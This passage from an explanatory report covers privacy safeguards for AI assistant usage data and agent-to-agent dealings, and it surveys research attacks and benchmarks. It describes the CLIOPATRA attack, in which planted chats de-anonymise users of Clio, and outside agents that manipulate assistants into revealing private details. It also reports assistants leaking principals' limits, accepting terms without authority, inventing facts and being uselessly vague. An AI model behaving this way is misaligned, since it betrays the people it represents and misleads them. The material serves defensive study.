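Minimum group sizes are a simpler safeguard. A company might publish a category only if at least 50 people fall into it. Fake participants defeat this rule as well, since 49 fake users and one real one make a group of 50. Readers can also sometimes work out the size of an omitted category by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. The report leaves out the "high" category because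 it is too small, but the reader can work out that it contains exactly one conversation.

Sun and colleagues wanted their AI school to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the server's owner. The processor encrypts the memory and gives a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so a phone can be set to send its data only to an approved program. The environment does not limit what that program releases, so if the program outputs transcripts, the company can read them.

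The sealed hardware can also leak information. Cheu and colleagues list the length of encrypted files, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory use as possible clues to the data inside. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk about Google's system, Tandon acknowledges known attacks on current hardware. Users also have to trust that the chip's manufacturer isn't colluding with the company that runs the server.

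### How Apple polls its users' devices

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple learns what people ask for when they create a Genmoji, a custom emoji made from a written description. Apple randomly selects devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics and asks whether they have seen a certain fragment of text. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, without an IP address or account identifier, and Apple adds up the replies. Apple sets the share of random answers so that hundreds of people must use a term before it can discover the term. Apple's post gives no value for ε.

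A simple version of the method shows why hundreds of people must use a word before Apple can detect it. Suppose each device is asked whether it has seen the word. It tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to choose between yes and no. A device that has seen the word then answers yes 75% of the time, and one that hasn't does so 25% of the time. This ratio of 3 corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If 10,000 devices reply, chance typically moves Apple's estimate of the number of users by almost 90, so Apple could detect a word that 500 people used but not one that only 20 used. A trusted server that added the noise after counting would be off by only about one at the same ε, but users would have to let it see their true answers.

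Whole emails are too varied for such polls, so Apple begins with invented ones. A language model writes many messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails, then reports which invented message is closest, adding noise to its answer. Apple learns which messages are chosen most often. It can then generate variants of them, perhaps with soccer in place of tennis, and repeat the process, or use the messages for training and testing.

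No real email leaves the device, but Apple can discover only topics that resemble something its model has already generated. The method would help an assistant summarise typical mail, but it would be much less useful for finding out why bookings fail on one airline's website.

### How Google analyses recordings in sealed servers

Google's system can read the real text. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works in Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that transcribes speech. If the user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service running in a trusted execution environment gives the decryption key only to those programs. Also inside a trusted execution environment, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts each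 transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Another program counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise and releases only the noisy counts to Google.

Google's developers can change the question they put to the model at any time, but even a question written to single out one user would produce only a noisy count. Google has published the code and records the approved programs in a public log, so outsiders can check what the servers run.

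Lagzdin and Ramage report a user-level ε of 1 for their example. Cheu and colleagues, who describe the same system in more detail, write that it currently protects each upload separately. The two descriptions agree if each phone uploads once per reporting period. If a phone uploads 50 recordings that all go into the same count, the ε for its owner could be as high as 50. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants weekly protection for each user must pay close attention to when devices upload, and they plan to group uploads by user on the server.

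The system also sets the cap on contributions automatically, near the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. This step needs noise too, because an attacker could otherwise surround one person's upload with 99 fake ones chosen so that the cap revealed that person's data. Tandon reports that the system runs only on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs, and that limits on speed and memory make larger models difficult.

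### How Anthropic summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio protects privacy with several filters instead of adding mathematical noise. A small language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group. Another model then grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and summaries that score 3 or higher pass.

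In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of this system. Kairouz works at Google and helped design its rival approach. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that a group reaches the minimum size with only one real person in it. The planted text also steers the summary toward that person's secret. The researchers invented 100 medical conversations and mixed them with real ones from a public collection. Their attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

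With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the attack named a disease for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. A guess from the known facts alone would have been right for 4 of those 17. Among 100,000 chats, the attack worked on only 2 of the 100 targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. These figures leave out the final privacy grade, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately and found unreliable.

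Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They saw only categories and counts, which Anthropic's staff had reviewed first. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these summaries and could not, though it did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, but has not published the numbers.

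Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It announces a study's dates only afterwards and draws a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. If the sample took one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into it. The target's own conversation would still be missing 999 times out of 1,000. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The risk to any one user looks small for now, but Anthropic can't give an upper limit for it. Differential privacy would guarantee a limit however many fake conversations an attacker planted.

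*Urania* (2025) describes Google's attempt to produce summaries like Clio's with such a guarantee. It groups the conversations with a differentially private method and writes the summaries from keywords that are common in each group, so the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting every personal detail. Google used Urania to study requests to its image model, Nano Banana, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). That study cites an earlier comparison in which evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without differential privacy, so the guarantee doesn't have to make the summaries worse.

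For safety work, Anthropic also runs a version of Clio that lets a small number of authorised staff link results to individual accounts, according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*.

### What these methods leave exposed

All three companies publish or study statistics. Training a model on transcripts creates a different risk, because the model can memorise passages and later reproduce them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Federated learning and secure aggregation don't prevent this, since the finished model still contains whatever it learned on the devices. Differential privacy can limit memorisation if the training software caps how far each user's data moves the weights and adds noise at every step, but the model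 loses some accuracy. Apple avoids the problem by not training its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

Differential privacy leaves facts about large groups intact because the company wants to learn them. Pooled bookings might show that people whose evening flight has just been cancelled will accept almost any price. A company could use that against such a traveller even if she had never shared any data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A bank learns from old loans which customers tend not to repay, and applies the pattern to someone who was never in the data. The EDPB doesn't count this as a failure of anonymisation. Its test is whether the same conclusion would follow if the person's records were missing, which is close to the comparison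 between D and D′.

Differential privacy protects small groups less than individuals but more than large groups. If ε is 1 for each user, the limit for ten users together is 10, so a count can reveal a good deal about a family or a small office. Anthropic's list of privacy harms includes learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation.

An assistant's records also contain information about many people who never consented to data sharing, and the user who turned it on could consent only for themselves. Tandon's sample recording is a short reminder to phone an insurance office, and it mentions a man's claim and policy number, a woman's email address and a client's home address. Several of the invented patients in the Clio attack were the user's father, daughter or friend.

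User-level protection covers everything in a user's records, including what they contain about relatives. It weakens for someone who appears in many users' records. If a landlord's 200 tenants all use the assistant, their mailboxes contain 200 sets of records about him, even if he has never used it himself. At ε = 1 per tenant, the limit on what a result can reveal about him is ε = 200, which is meaningless. To protect him properly, the company would have to recognise him in all those mailboxes and cap the total contribution of records about him, which would mean tracking people who aren't its customers.

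### When EU law treats data as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, which is data that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymous data has codes in place of names, and someone keeps the information that links the codes to the names. It is still personal data for anyone who can make that link.

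The leading recent ruling concerns comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected the comments and passed some of them to the firm Deloitte in pseudonymous form, without telling the writers it would. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), issued on 4 September, the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymous data may be anonymous, and so not personal data, for a recipient who cannot identify the writers. But the agency could identify them when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

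If an assistant company removes names from its users' bookings but keeps the originals, the edited records would still be personal data for the company. They might not be personal data for an independent laboratory that received only the edited records. According to the European Data Protection Board, they would be personal data for a contractor that analysed them on the company's behalf, because the company's ability to identify people also counts for the contractor.

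The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They set out three criteria. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to match it to records about the same person elsewhere, or support a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. The chance of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. A dataset counts as anonymous only if this holds for everyone in it, which would include the landlord.

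The draft also warns companies not to call data "de-identified" if people in it can still be identified. Meta uses that word for the lessons it collects from Muse, which under the draft would be accurate only if no one could realistically trace a lesson to a person. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that EU governments want to keep the current legal definition of personal data, though they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

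Data that is anonymous in this sense becomes personal again once identification is a realistic possibility. The EDPB's test takes into account the cost, time and technology that identification would require, so a dataset that was anonymous when an investigator needed several hours to identify each person may not be anonymous when an AI agent can do it for less than $4.

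## How one person's assistant deals with another's

The stranded traveller's bigger problem was Friday's two o'clock meeting, because her assistant could only write to her colleagues and wait. Suppose the traveller, Ruth, needs just one colleague, Omar, to agree to a new time, and he has an assistant too. Ruth's assistant first has to find Omar's, and each has to verify that the other acts for the person it names. Omar's assistant then checks what Ruth's is allowed to ask. The two exchange offers until they find a time that suits both people, commit to it, and record what they agreed.

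People take most of these steps without noticing. Ruth has Omar's number, recognises his voice and knows roughly what one colleague may ask another. Software needs an explicit substitute for each.

### Assistants that text or email each other

Assistants with their own mailboxes, such as Instinct's, can email each other. Ruth's assistant could ask Omar's whether he can do three o'clock instead of two. The assistants' suppliers don't have to agree on anything, Ruth and Omar can both read the exchange later, and Omar can answer the email himself if he has no assistant.

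But an email contains little that a harness can check. Anyone can write an email claiming to come from Ruth's assistant. "Three works" may be a firm acceptance or only mean that the hour is free. If no answer arrives, Ruth's assistant can't tell whether Omar's is waiting for his approval, has refused, or never received the message. Since the 1990s, calendar invitations have partly solved these problems for meetings. An invitation is a small file with a fixed format for proposing, accepting, declining and countering a time. No equally common format exists for splitting a bill or selling a bicycle.

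TalkTo's *Messaging for agents* describes a chat service built for this purpose. It works with Muse, Hermes, OpenClaw and Town as well as coding agents, and costs $12 a month for up to four people. The person who creates a server, the shared space for chats, adds people one at a time and can remove them. Every agent on the server can read every channel and every direct chat. That may suit a team on one project, but if Ruth and Omar shared a server with their manager, the manager's assistant could read anything Omar's assistant told Ruth's about why he was busy.

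### The A2A protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, gives agents from different suppliers a common way to describe themselves and hand each other work. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The foundation is a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A in August. The current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026, and the project has since moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs.

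Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's identity, skills, web address and login requirements. A message consists of text, files, links or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state and a history. An artifact is whatever the task produces.

If Omar's assistant used A2A, Ruth's assistant would fetch its card and might find "arrange meetings" among its skills. Ruth's assistant would log in as the card requires and send a message asking to move Friday's meeting to three. Omar's assistant would open a task and return its identifier, which Ruth's assistant could use to follow the task from "submitted" to "working" and "completed". The task's result, or artifact, would be the new time. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* also lists the states "rejected" and "authorisation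 required", so Ruth's assistant can now tell a refusal from a lack of reply. If it loses the identifier, it can request a list of its tasks, which earlier versions didn't allow.

Ruth's assistant never sees Omar's calendar in this exchange. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller gets its card, the state of the task and the result, but not its memory, tools or plans. If Ruth's assistant instead had access to Omar's calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, it would read his appointments and judge for itself when he was free. With A2A, it asks Omar's assistant, which decides how to answer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an account by an engineer at the data company Eon, distinguishes the two protocols by "who owns the meaning of the answer".

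Most known users of the A2A standard are businesses. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations behind it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms, and ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use it to connect work across their products. But backing a standard commits a company to little, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Unlike two friends whose assistants deal with each other, businesses that connect their agents usually also have contracts, and administrators who decide which agents may connect.

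### What each step still lacks

An A2A agent normally publishes its card at a fixed address on its owner's web domain. Most people, unlike clinics, don't have a domain. Ghumare explains that a card can include a "tenant" code, which the caller repeats with every request. This would let one company host many people's assistants at a single address. Ruth's assistant would still have to learn which card was Omar's from Omar or a directory, and a public directory would also make it easier for strangers to find him.

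Eon's assistant chooses which agent to consult partly from the self-descriptions on the agents' cards, so a flattering description could attract work that the agent does badly. Eon added a switch that can limit an agent to requests in which a user names it. Eon also checks the web address it receives for each agent, so that a malicious address can't direct Eon's server to Eon's internal systems.

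Proving whom an assistant acts for is harder than finding the assistant. Web certificates and logins can show that a message came from a particular company's servers, but those servers may serve a million people. Eon had a milder form of this problem. Its teams define "active customer" differently, so an agent has to know who is asking before it can answer, and A2A has no standard place for that information. Eon puts the person's identity in the conversation's label. According to an Eon engineer's account for the Agentic AI Foundation, this works because Eon runs the agents at both ends, and A2A version 1.0 discourages the practice between parties that don't know how each other will read the label.

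Even a standard field would contain only an unverified claim unless someone both sides trust vouched for it. The Linux Foundation has taken in the Agent Name Service, a project meant to give agents verifiable identities and help others find them. For two people who already know each other, a personal introduction may be enough. Omar could send Ruth a code from his own phone, and her assistant could require that code from any assistant claiming to be his.

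Once Omar's assistant has identified Ruth's assistant as the sender of a request, it has to determine what Ruth may ask. A2A lets an agent require named permissions, such as the one Eon requires for running a query, but the agent's operator decides what each permission covers. The protocol has no standard record of what Omar has consented to, or for how long. It also has no standard way to express that Ruth is a colleague who may learn when he is free but not where he is.

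Today's protections limit which data an assistant can read, but not what it shares with other assistants. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, explains that when an assistant requests all emails, code it can't control limits the search to its own user's mail. This keeps Ruth's assistant out of Omar's mailbox, but Omar's own assistant may read all his mail and has to choose what to pass on. Hylak gives the example of a post by Aaron Via, who had his Instinct ask his sister's for her Netflix code. It's unclear from the post whether the sister's assistant checked with her first. A harness could enforce a rule against giving out codes if it recognised them in outgoing text, but subtler limits depend on the model keeping to them in conversation.

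A2A provides a way to send offers but doesn't define what counts as one. Two suppliers can agree on a structured format, or their assistants can use ordinary sentences, in which case "Friday at three" is ambiguous if Ruth has flown to another time zone. A usable offer also needs an expiry time and a clear statement of whether accepting it is binding.

Somebody else may book three o'clock with Ruth while Omar is still considering it. Assistants could handle this in two phases, as databases do with similar conflicts. Each assistant places a temporary hold on the hour, and the booking becomes final only after every side has confirmed. If anyone refuses or the deadline passes, all of them release their holds. This method matters more with Ruth's four colleagues than with one, because a single refusal undoes the whole arrangement. The assistants also need a limit on reopening an agreement, which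 would have stopped the Electric Elves proxy from postponing one meeting almost fifty times.

For purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, adds signed "mandates" that record what the user has authorised the assistant to buy and on what terms. The seller and the payment company can check a mandate before payment, but the mandate doesn't cover what the assistants may tell each other while negotiating.

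A task in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol comes with a history, which helps record what the assistants agreed, but the protocol doesn't require both sides to sign a common record. If Omar sells Ruth a bicycle and their assistants' copies show different prices, neither copy settles the dispute. If both assistants signed the final terms with cryptographic keys, neither could plausibly deny them later.

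A record should also show where an answer came from. Eon's engineer gives the example of an agent that reports 41,203 successful tasks in a week. A second person can't check the figure without knowing what the agent counted, so Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends this information with the answer. Similarly, a record that says "Omar agreed" should show whether Omar approved the new time himself or his assistant accepted it under a standing permission.

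### Instinct's trust network

Instinct avoids several of these difficulties by running the assistants on both sides. Its founder, Noah Shinn, described this arrangement to Patrick O'Shaughnessy on the podcast Invest Like the Best on 28 September 2026, the day the company announced a $1 billion funding round. The episode's English summary calls the arrangement the "trusted network", and Huxiu has published the conversation in Chinese. The description that follows is the company's own account of its product.

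Users link only to people they fully trust, and each relationship has its own level of access. Spouses may share most of their private information, while ordinary colleagues may see only each other's free hours and emails about their shared project. Users can withdraw any access they have granted. To arrange a meeting, a user tells the assistant to find a time with someone that week. The two assistants agree on a time in the background and add the meeting to the calendar.

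Shinn also said that if a colleague's assistant used its calendar access to look for other private information, the user's Instinct would raise an alarm and block the attempt. He expects social pressure to help too, since prying through an assistant would damage the trust between the two people.

Some of the levels he describes are harder to enforce than others. Ordinary software can work out exactly when Omar is free, but deciding which of his emails concern a shared project takes judgement. An email about the project may also include the fact that he will be in hospital next week. Letting a colleague access his inbox is therefore much riskier than letting them see his free hours, although both belong to the same level.

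Shinn's most detailed example is a group of about six friends whose assistants plan an outing every weekend. The assistants compare the friends' free time, interests and recent Spotify listening, then pick a small show or event that everyone might enjoy. Before, one of the friends had to suggest something, and the group chat often ended without a plan. On one occasion the friends had Instinct order a large Uber. It planned a route past all their homes and gave each of them a few minutes' notice of when to come downstairs.

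The outing is easier to arrange than a sale because none of the friends gains by misleading the others. Arranging it still requires their schedules, tastes and pick-up points. If one company supplies all their assistants, it can combine this information without the friends showing it to one another, but the company then has all of it. It can also find and identify everyone from its own customer records. A seventh friend who used Muse would probably have to make plans by text.

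### What each side learns from arranging a meeting

Ruth and Omar need to exchange far less. Suppose Friday has eight one-hour slots between nine and five. Ruth is free at ten, one, three and four, and Omar at nine, eleven, three and four, so they could meet at three or four.

If Ruth and Omar share their whole calendars, either one's assistant can immediately find times when both are free, but Omar may also learn about Ruth's physiotherapy and Ruth about his job interview. Most calendar software offers a free/busy view that hides what each appointment is for, but it still shows all eight hours, including the ones that don't matter for the meeting.

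Ruth's assistant could instead propose one slot at a time. Going through the day in order, it offers ten and one, which Omar's assistant declines, and then three, which Omar's assistant accepts. Omar now knows three hours when Ruth was free. If he knows that her assistant proposes times in order, he can also infer that she was busy at nine, eleven, noon and two, because it skipped them. He has then learned whether she was free in seven of her eight hours, while she has learned this for only three of his.

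Proposing Ruth's free hours in random order removes that clue. If she has f free hours and c of them suit Omar, the average number of proposals is (f + 1)/(c + 1), because the c suitable hours divide the f − c unsuitable ones into c + 1 groups of equal average size, and her assistant goes through only the first group before reaching a suitable hour. Here the average is 5/3, or about 1.7, and each proposal reveals one hour of each person's day. The busiest people reveal the most. If Ruth had twelve free hours in a week and only one suited Omar, the average would be 6.5 proposals.

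A third possibility is to compute only the overlap. A company that runs both assistants can do this on its own server. Assistants from different suppliers can use a method called private set intersection, in which neither hands over its list in readable form. Scrambling the names of the free hours with a public formula wouldn't be enough, because Omar's assistant could scramble all eight hours itself and look for matches. Each assistant therefore adds a secret number, a for Ruth's and b for Omar's:

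1. Both use the same public formula to turn each hour s into a large number, h(s).
2. Ruth's assistant sends h(s)^a for each of her free hours. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h(s).
3. Omar's assistant raises each of these to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends h(t)^b for each of his own free hours t, in random order.
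4. Ruth's assistant raises Omar's numbers to the power a and compares the two lists. Since (h^a)^b equals (h^b)^a, the numbers match for the hours when both are free.

Ruth's assistant finds that she and Omar are both free at three and four o'clock, and tells Omar's assistant. Each assistant also learns how many free hours the other person has, unless the other assistant adds dummy entries.

The overlap still reveals more than the two possible meeting times. Ruth was free at ten and one, but neither hour is in the result, so she can conclude that Omar is busy then. Each of them now knows whether the other is free at four different hours, which is more than random proposals reveal on average in this example. To reveal less, the calculation could return just one of the shared hours, chosen at random. Returning the earliest would again tell Ruth that Omar is busy at ten and one.

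| Method | What Omar learns about Ruth's Friday | What Ruth learns about Omar's Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Whole calendars | All eight hours, with reasons | All eight hours, with reasons |
| Free/busy view | All eight hours | All eight hours |
| Proposals in order of time | Seven hours | Three hours |
| Proposals in random order | One to three hours | One to three hours |
| Full overlap | Four hours | Four hours |
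| One shared hour, chosen at random | One hour | One hour |

A larger group gives its members some privacy. If Ruth's assistant computes the free times she shares with all four colleagues together and ten o'clock is missing, she learns only that at least one of them is busy then.

All these figures depend on the assistants entering true information. Ruth's assistant could pretend that she was free all day, and the full overlap would then be a complete list of Omar's free hours. The cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because it protects what an assistant enters but doesn't check whether it is true. Proposals have a similar weakness, since an assistant can offer times it doesn't want just to see whether Omar is busy. Binding offers would discourage this, because if Omar's assistant accepted, Ruth would have to attend the meeting or cancel on a colleague. Omar's assistant could also limit how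 many times Ruth's may propose in a week.

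## What assistants reveal to other people's assistants, and whose instructions they follow

Ruth's and Omar's assistants needed to share only free hours to move their meeting. Most other information has no such clear boundary between what to share and what to keep private. In Hylak's example of two flatmates, one flatmate's assistant should be able to ask the other's whether he has bought dish soap recently, but not what his most embarrassing purchase ever was. His assistant needs the same list of orders to answer either question.

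### Why permissions can't separate the two questions

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is and what conditions apply. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of a patient who shares medical information with her doctor. This fits the norms, but the doctor would break them by passing the information to the patient's employer. Flatmates normally know whether there is soap in the kitchen, so the first question is ordinary, but the second is about something flatmates don't normally know about each other.

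Hylak argues that the harness can't enforce this distinction. It can allow or block access to the list of orders, but an assistant with access can answer both questions. The harness could ask the user to approve every answer, but Hylak expects that people would get so many requests that they would turn them off. He concludes that protection will have to move from the harness to the model, which would need to understand the "social contract" between flatmates, colleagues or partners. Classifiers that screen messages might help.

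Fixed rules still work where the same rule applies to everyone. Hylak describes a fault in Meta's AI support assistant, which would send a password reset for any account to whatever email address the requester supplied. Nobody should be able to reset a stranger's password, and software that worked out which account belonged to the requester would have prevented it. No equally simple rule covers what one flatmate may learn about another.

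Hylak also suggests giving separate assistants narrower access and letting them talk to each other. An assistant that helps with someone's mental health needs a lot of private information, but it doesn't need to be able to email a colleague. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act does not adequately protect contextual integrity when an agent works across someone's personal and professional life.

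### How much assistants reveal

If Hylak is right, people's privacy will depend on how well models judge what to share. Gomaa and colleagues tested this with 12 invented users. They gave each user's assistant access to emails, bank records, medical history and a calendar, and had it plan a trip, choose insurance or look for a home. The assistant had to work with an outside company's agent, which had the available options and prices. The company's agent made 611 attempts to get private details, each with a plausible reason. For example, it asked about a user's retirement plans, saying they would help it find a home suited to an active life.

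One of the invented emails shows why this is difficult. A woman tells her partner what she wants in their first home, including two or three bedrooms because they hope to have children. She also mentions a fertility appointment and her father's promotion. The estate agent needs to know the number of bedrooms but not the reason for it, so the assistant has to share one without revealing the other.

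On the travel tasks, the attempts succeeded 27.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.5% against GPT-5, with the five other models in between. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the insurance and housing tasks when it had to share something but could have been vaguer, giving away the private details in 91% to 94% of those attempts. It also revealed facts unrelated to the task in 58% to 72% of the attempts to get them.

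Models that produced more complete plans generally leaked more. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked in only 32.5% of attempts but completed 65% of the required parts of its plans, compared with 97% for GPT-5. OpenAI's o3-mini was an exception, leaking about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash while producing less complete plans.

Assistants also leak private information when nobody is trying to trick them. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 simulated negotiations among three to seven agents, over matters such as budgets and admissions. Each agent had private facts that affected what it could accept. In one negotiation, a public official needed a deal on renewable energy within six months because of a data centre he could not mention. His agent let slip that a "new mega project" was coming.

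In half of the tests, the instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for disclosing them. GPT-5 still revealed 25.0% of these facts at least in part, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7% and GPT-4 56.0%. When the agents had to work out what was private, the figures were 35.1%, 56.0% and 61.4%. Most of the leaks were hints rather than full disclosures, but even a hint that someone is in a hurry can weaken their position.

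*PiSAs* (2026), which compares privacy tests of this kind, points out that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each private fact without judging who may receive it. MAGPIE therefore measures only one part of contextual integrity, how well agents keep secrets, and would give a perfect score to an assistant that never told anyone about the soap.

When an assistant bargains, its most valuable secret is often its principal's limit, the worst deal they would accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download) as negotiators over refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales. Every model faced a scripted program that followed the same rules. The models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. One assistant asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if she got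 less than $145, and she got exactly $145.

Liu measured the price of such a disclosure with a score for each deal:

surplus = (v − r)/(v* − r)

Here v is the value of the deal to the principal, r is the worst the principal would accept, and v* is the best result a faithful agent could reach. If Omar would sell his bicycle for as little as $100 and could get at most $200, a price of $170 would score 0.70. A simple rule-based negotiator that did not reveal its limit scored 0.70 on average. When Liu added one sentence that stated the limit, the score fell to zero, as if Omar had sold for $100. This is a worst case, because the scripted opponent always offered exactly the limit once it was revealed. Language models often fail to exploit such information.

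An assistant can also fail its principal in a deal that looks successful. Liu found that 48% of all agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. For example, some assistants accepted terms they should have checked with the principal first. The best model reached the right outcome without any breach in 75% of negotiations, and the worst in 6%. A rule-based program did so in 92%, though Liu wrote it with knowledge of how the test worked.

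The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. GPT-5 leaked much less than the older GPT-4 in the negotiations that Juneja and colleagues ran, but it leaked more than any other model tested when Gomaa and colleagues had an outside agent press for details. Newer models may be better at keeping a secret until someone gives them a plausible reason to share it. Liu found no significant link between a model's size and its faithfulness. None of these tests included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so today's leading assistants may do better or worse.

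### What privacy costs in finished tasks

Protecting private information can make it harder to reach an agreement. In the negotiations that Juneja and colleagues ran, agents that leaked more private information generally met more of the goals. Full agreement among all the agents was rare for every model. GPT-4 did best, reaching it in 13.5% of negotiations when the instructions didn't say what was private and 9.2% when they did. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached it.

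*PAC-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback more directly. In each of 100 scenarios, two agents representing different organisations had to produce something together, such as a schedule. Each agent had private information and written rules about what it could not disclose. The table gives each model's averages across four partner models, in conversations that the model started.

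| Model that starts | Task completed without privacy rules | Task completed with privacy rules | Task completed and rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |

The two stronger models' task completion rates were about 10 percentage points lower under the privacy rules. The two weaker models completed slightly more tasks under the rules, but met fewer of the separate requirements within each task. Even GPT-5.1 both completed the task and followed the rules only about half the time.

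About three quarters of the most serious rule breaches came in an agent's first three messages. Other agents were too careful to be useful. In about 35% of the cases Park and colleagues sampled, agents gave answers too vague to act on, and their partners kept asking for clarification.

Agents that could not share a fact sometimes made one up, and this accounted for 41% of the failed tasks in the sample. If Omar's assistant did this with his calendar, it might offer Ruth a precise time for a meeting when he was actually busy. An honest refusal would be better, because her assistant could then suggest another time.

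Better instructions helped only a little. When Park and colleagues removed the general instruction to protect privacy, the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking the rules fell by 6.6 points. Asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not raise that share. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, more elaborate instructions. The model committed fewer breaches but reached agreement in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%.

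### Filters between assistants

Hylak's argument assumes that assistants talk to each other in ordinary language. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restores some hard limits by placing two filters, or firewalls, around the user's assistant to restrict what can pass between it and other assistants.

The first filter converts incoming messages into a form with fixed fields, such as room type and price per night. The form has no field for flattery, false urgency or hidden commands. A language model fills in the form, and ordinary code deletes anything the form doesn't allow. The code also replaces names with labels, so a hotel with an instruction hidden in its name would reach the assistant as "hotel_3". An attacker might fool the model that fills in the form, but the code would still check the result.

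The second filter makes the user's data less specific before the assistant receives it. Another model, following rules for the type of task, might replace a home address with "the Paris area" or an exact age with "adult". This model never receives the outsider's messages, so the outsider can't persuade it to make an exception.

The flatmates' form might have one field for household supplies and none for other purchases. The first filter would then remove the embarrassing question, and the second would hide the embarrassing order from the assistant.

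Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters with the same users and attacks that Gomaa and colleagues used. The security attacks in the table are meant to make the assistant do something its user doesn't want, such as cancel an appointment or buy an unnecessary extra. The figures are for GPT-5 on the travel tasks.

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeed | Security attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
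| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less specific data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed form only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Across all three types of task, the two filters together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%. The plans mostly stayed as good or improved, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to process. Gemini 2.5 Pro's travel plans, however, became slightly less complete.

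On a subset of the attacks, a simpler filter that either shares a record in full or blocks it let 67.3% of the privacy attacks succeed, compared with 5.5% for the two firewalls. An email about a new home is relevant to an estate agent, so this kind of filter would share all of it, including the fertility appointment.

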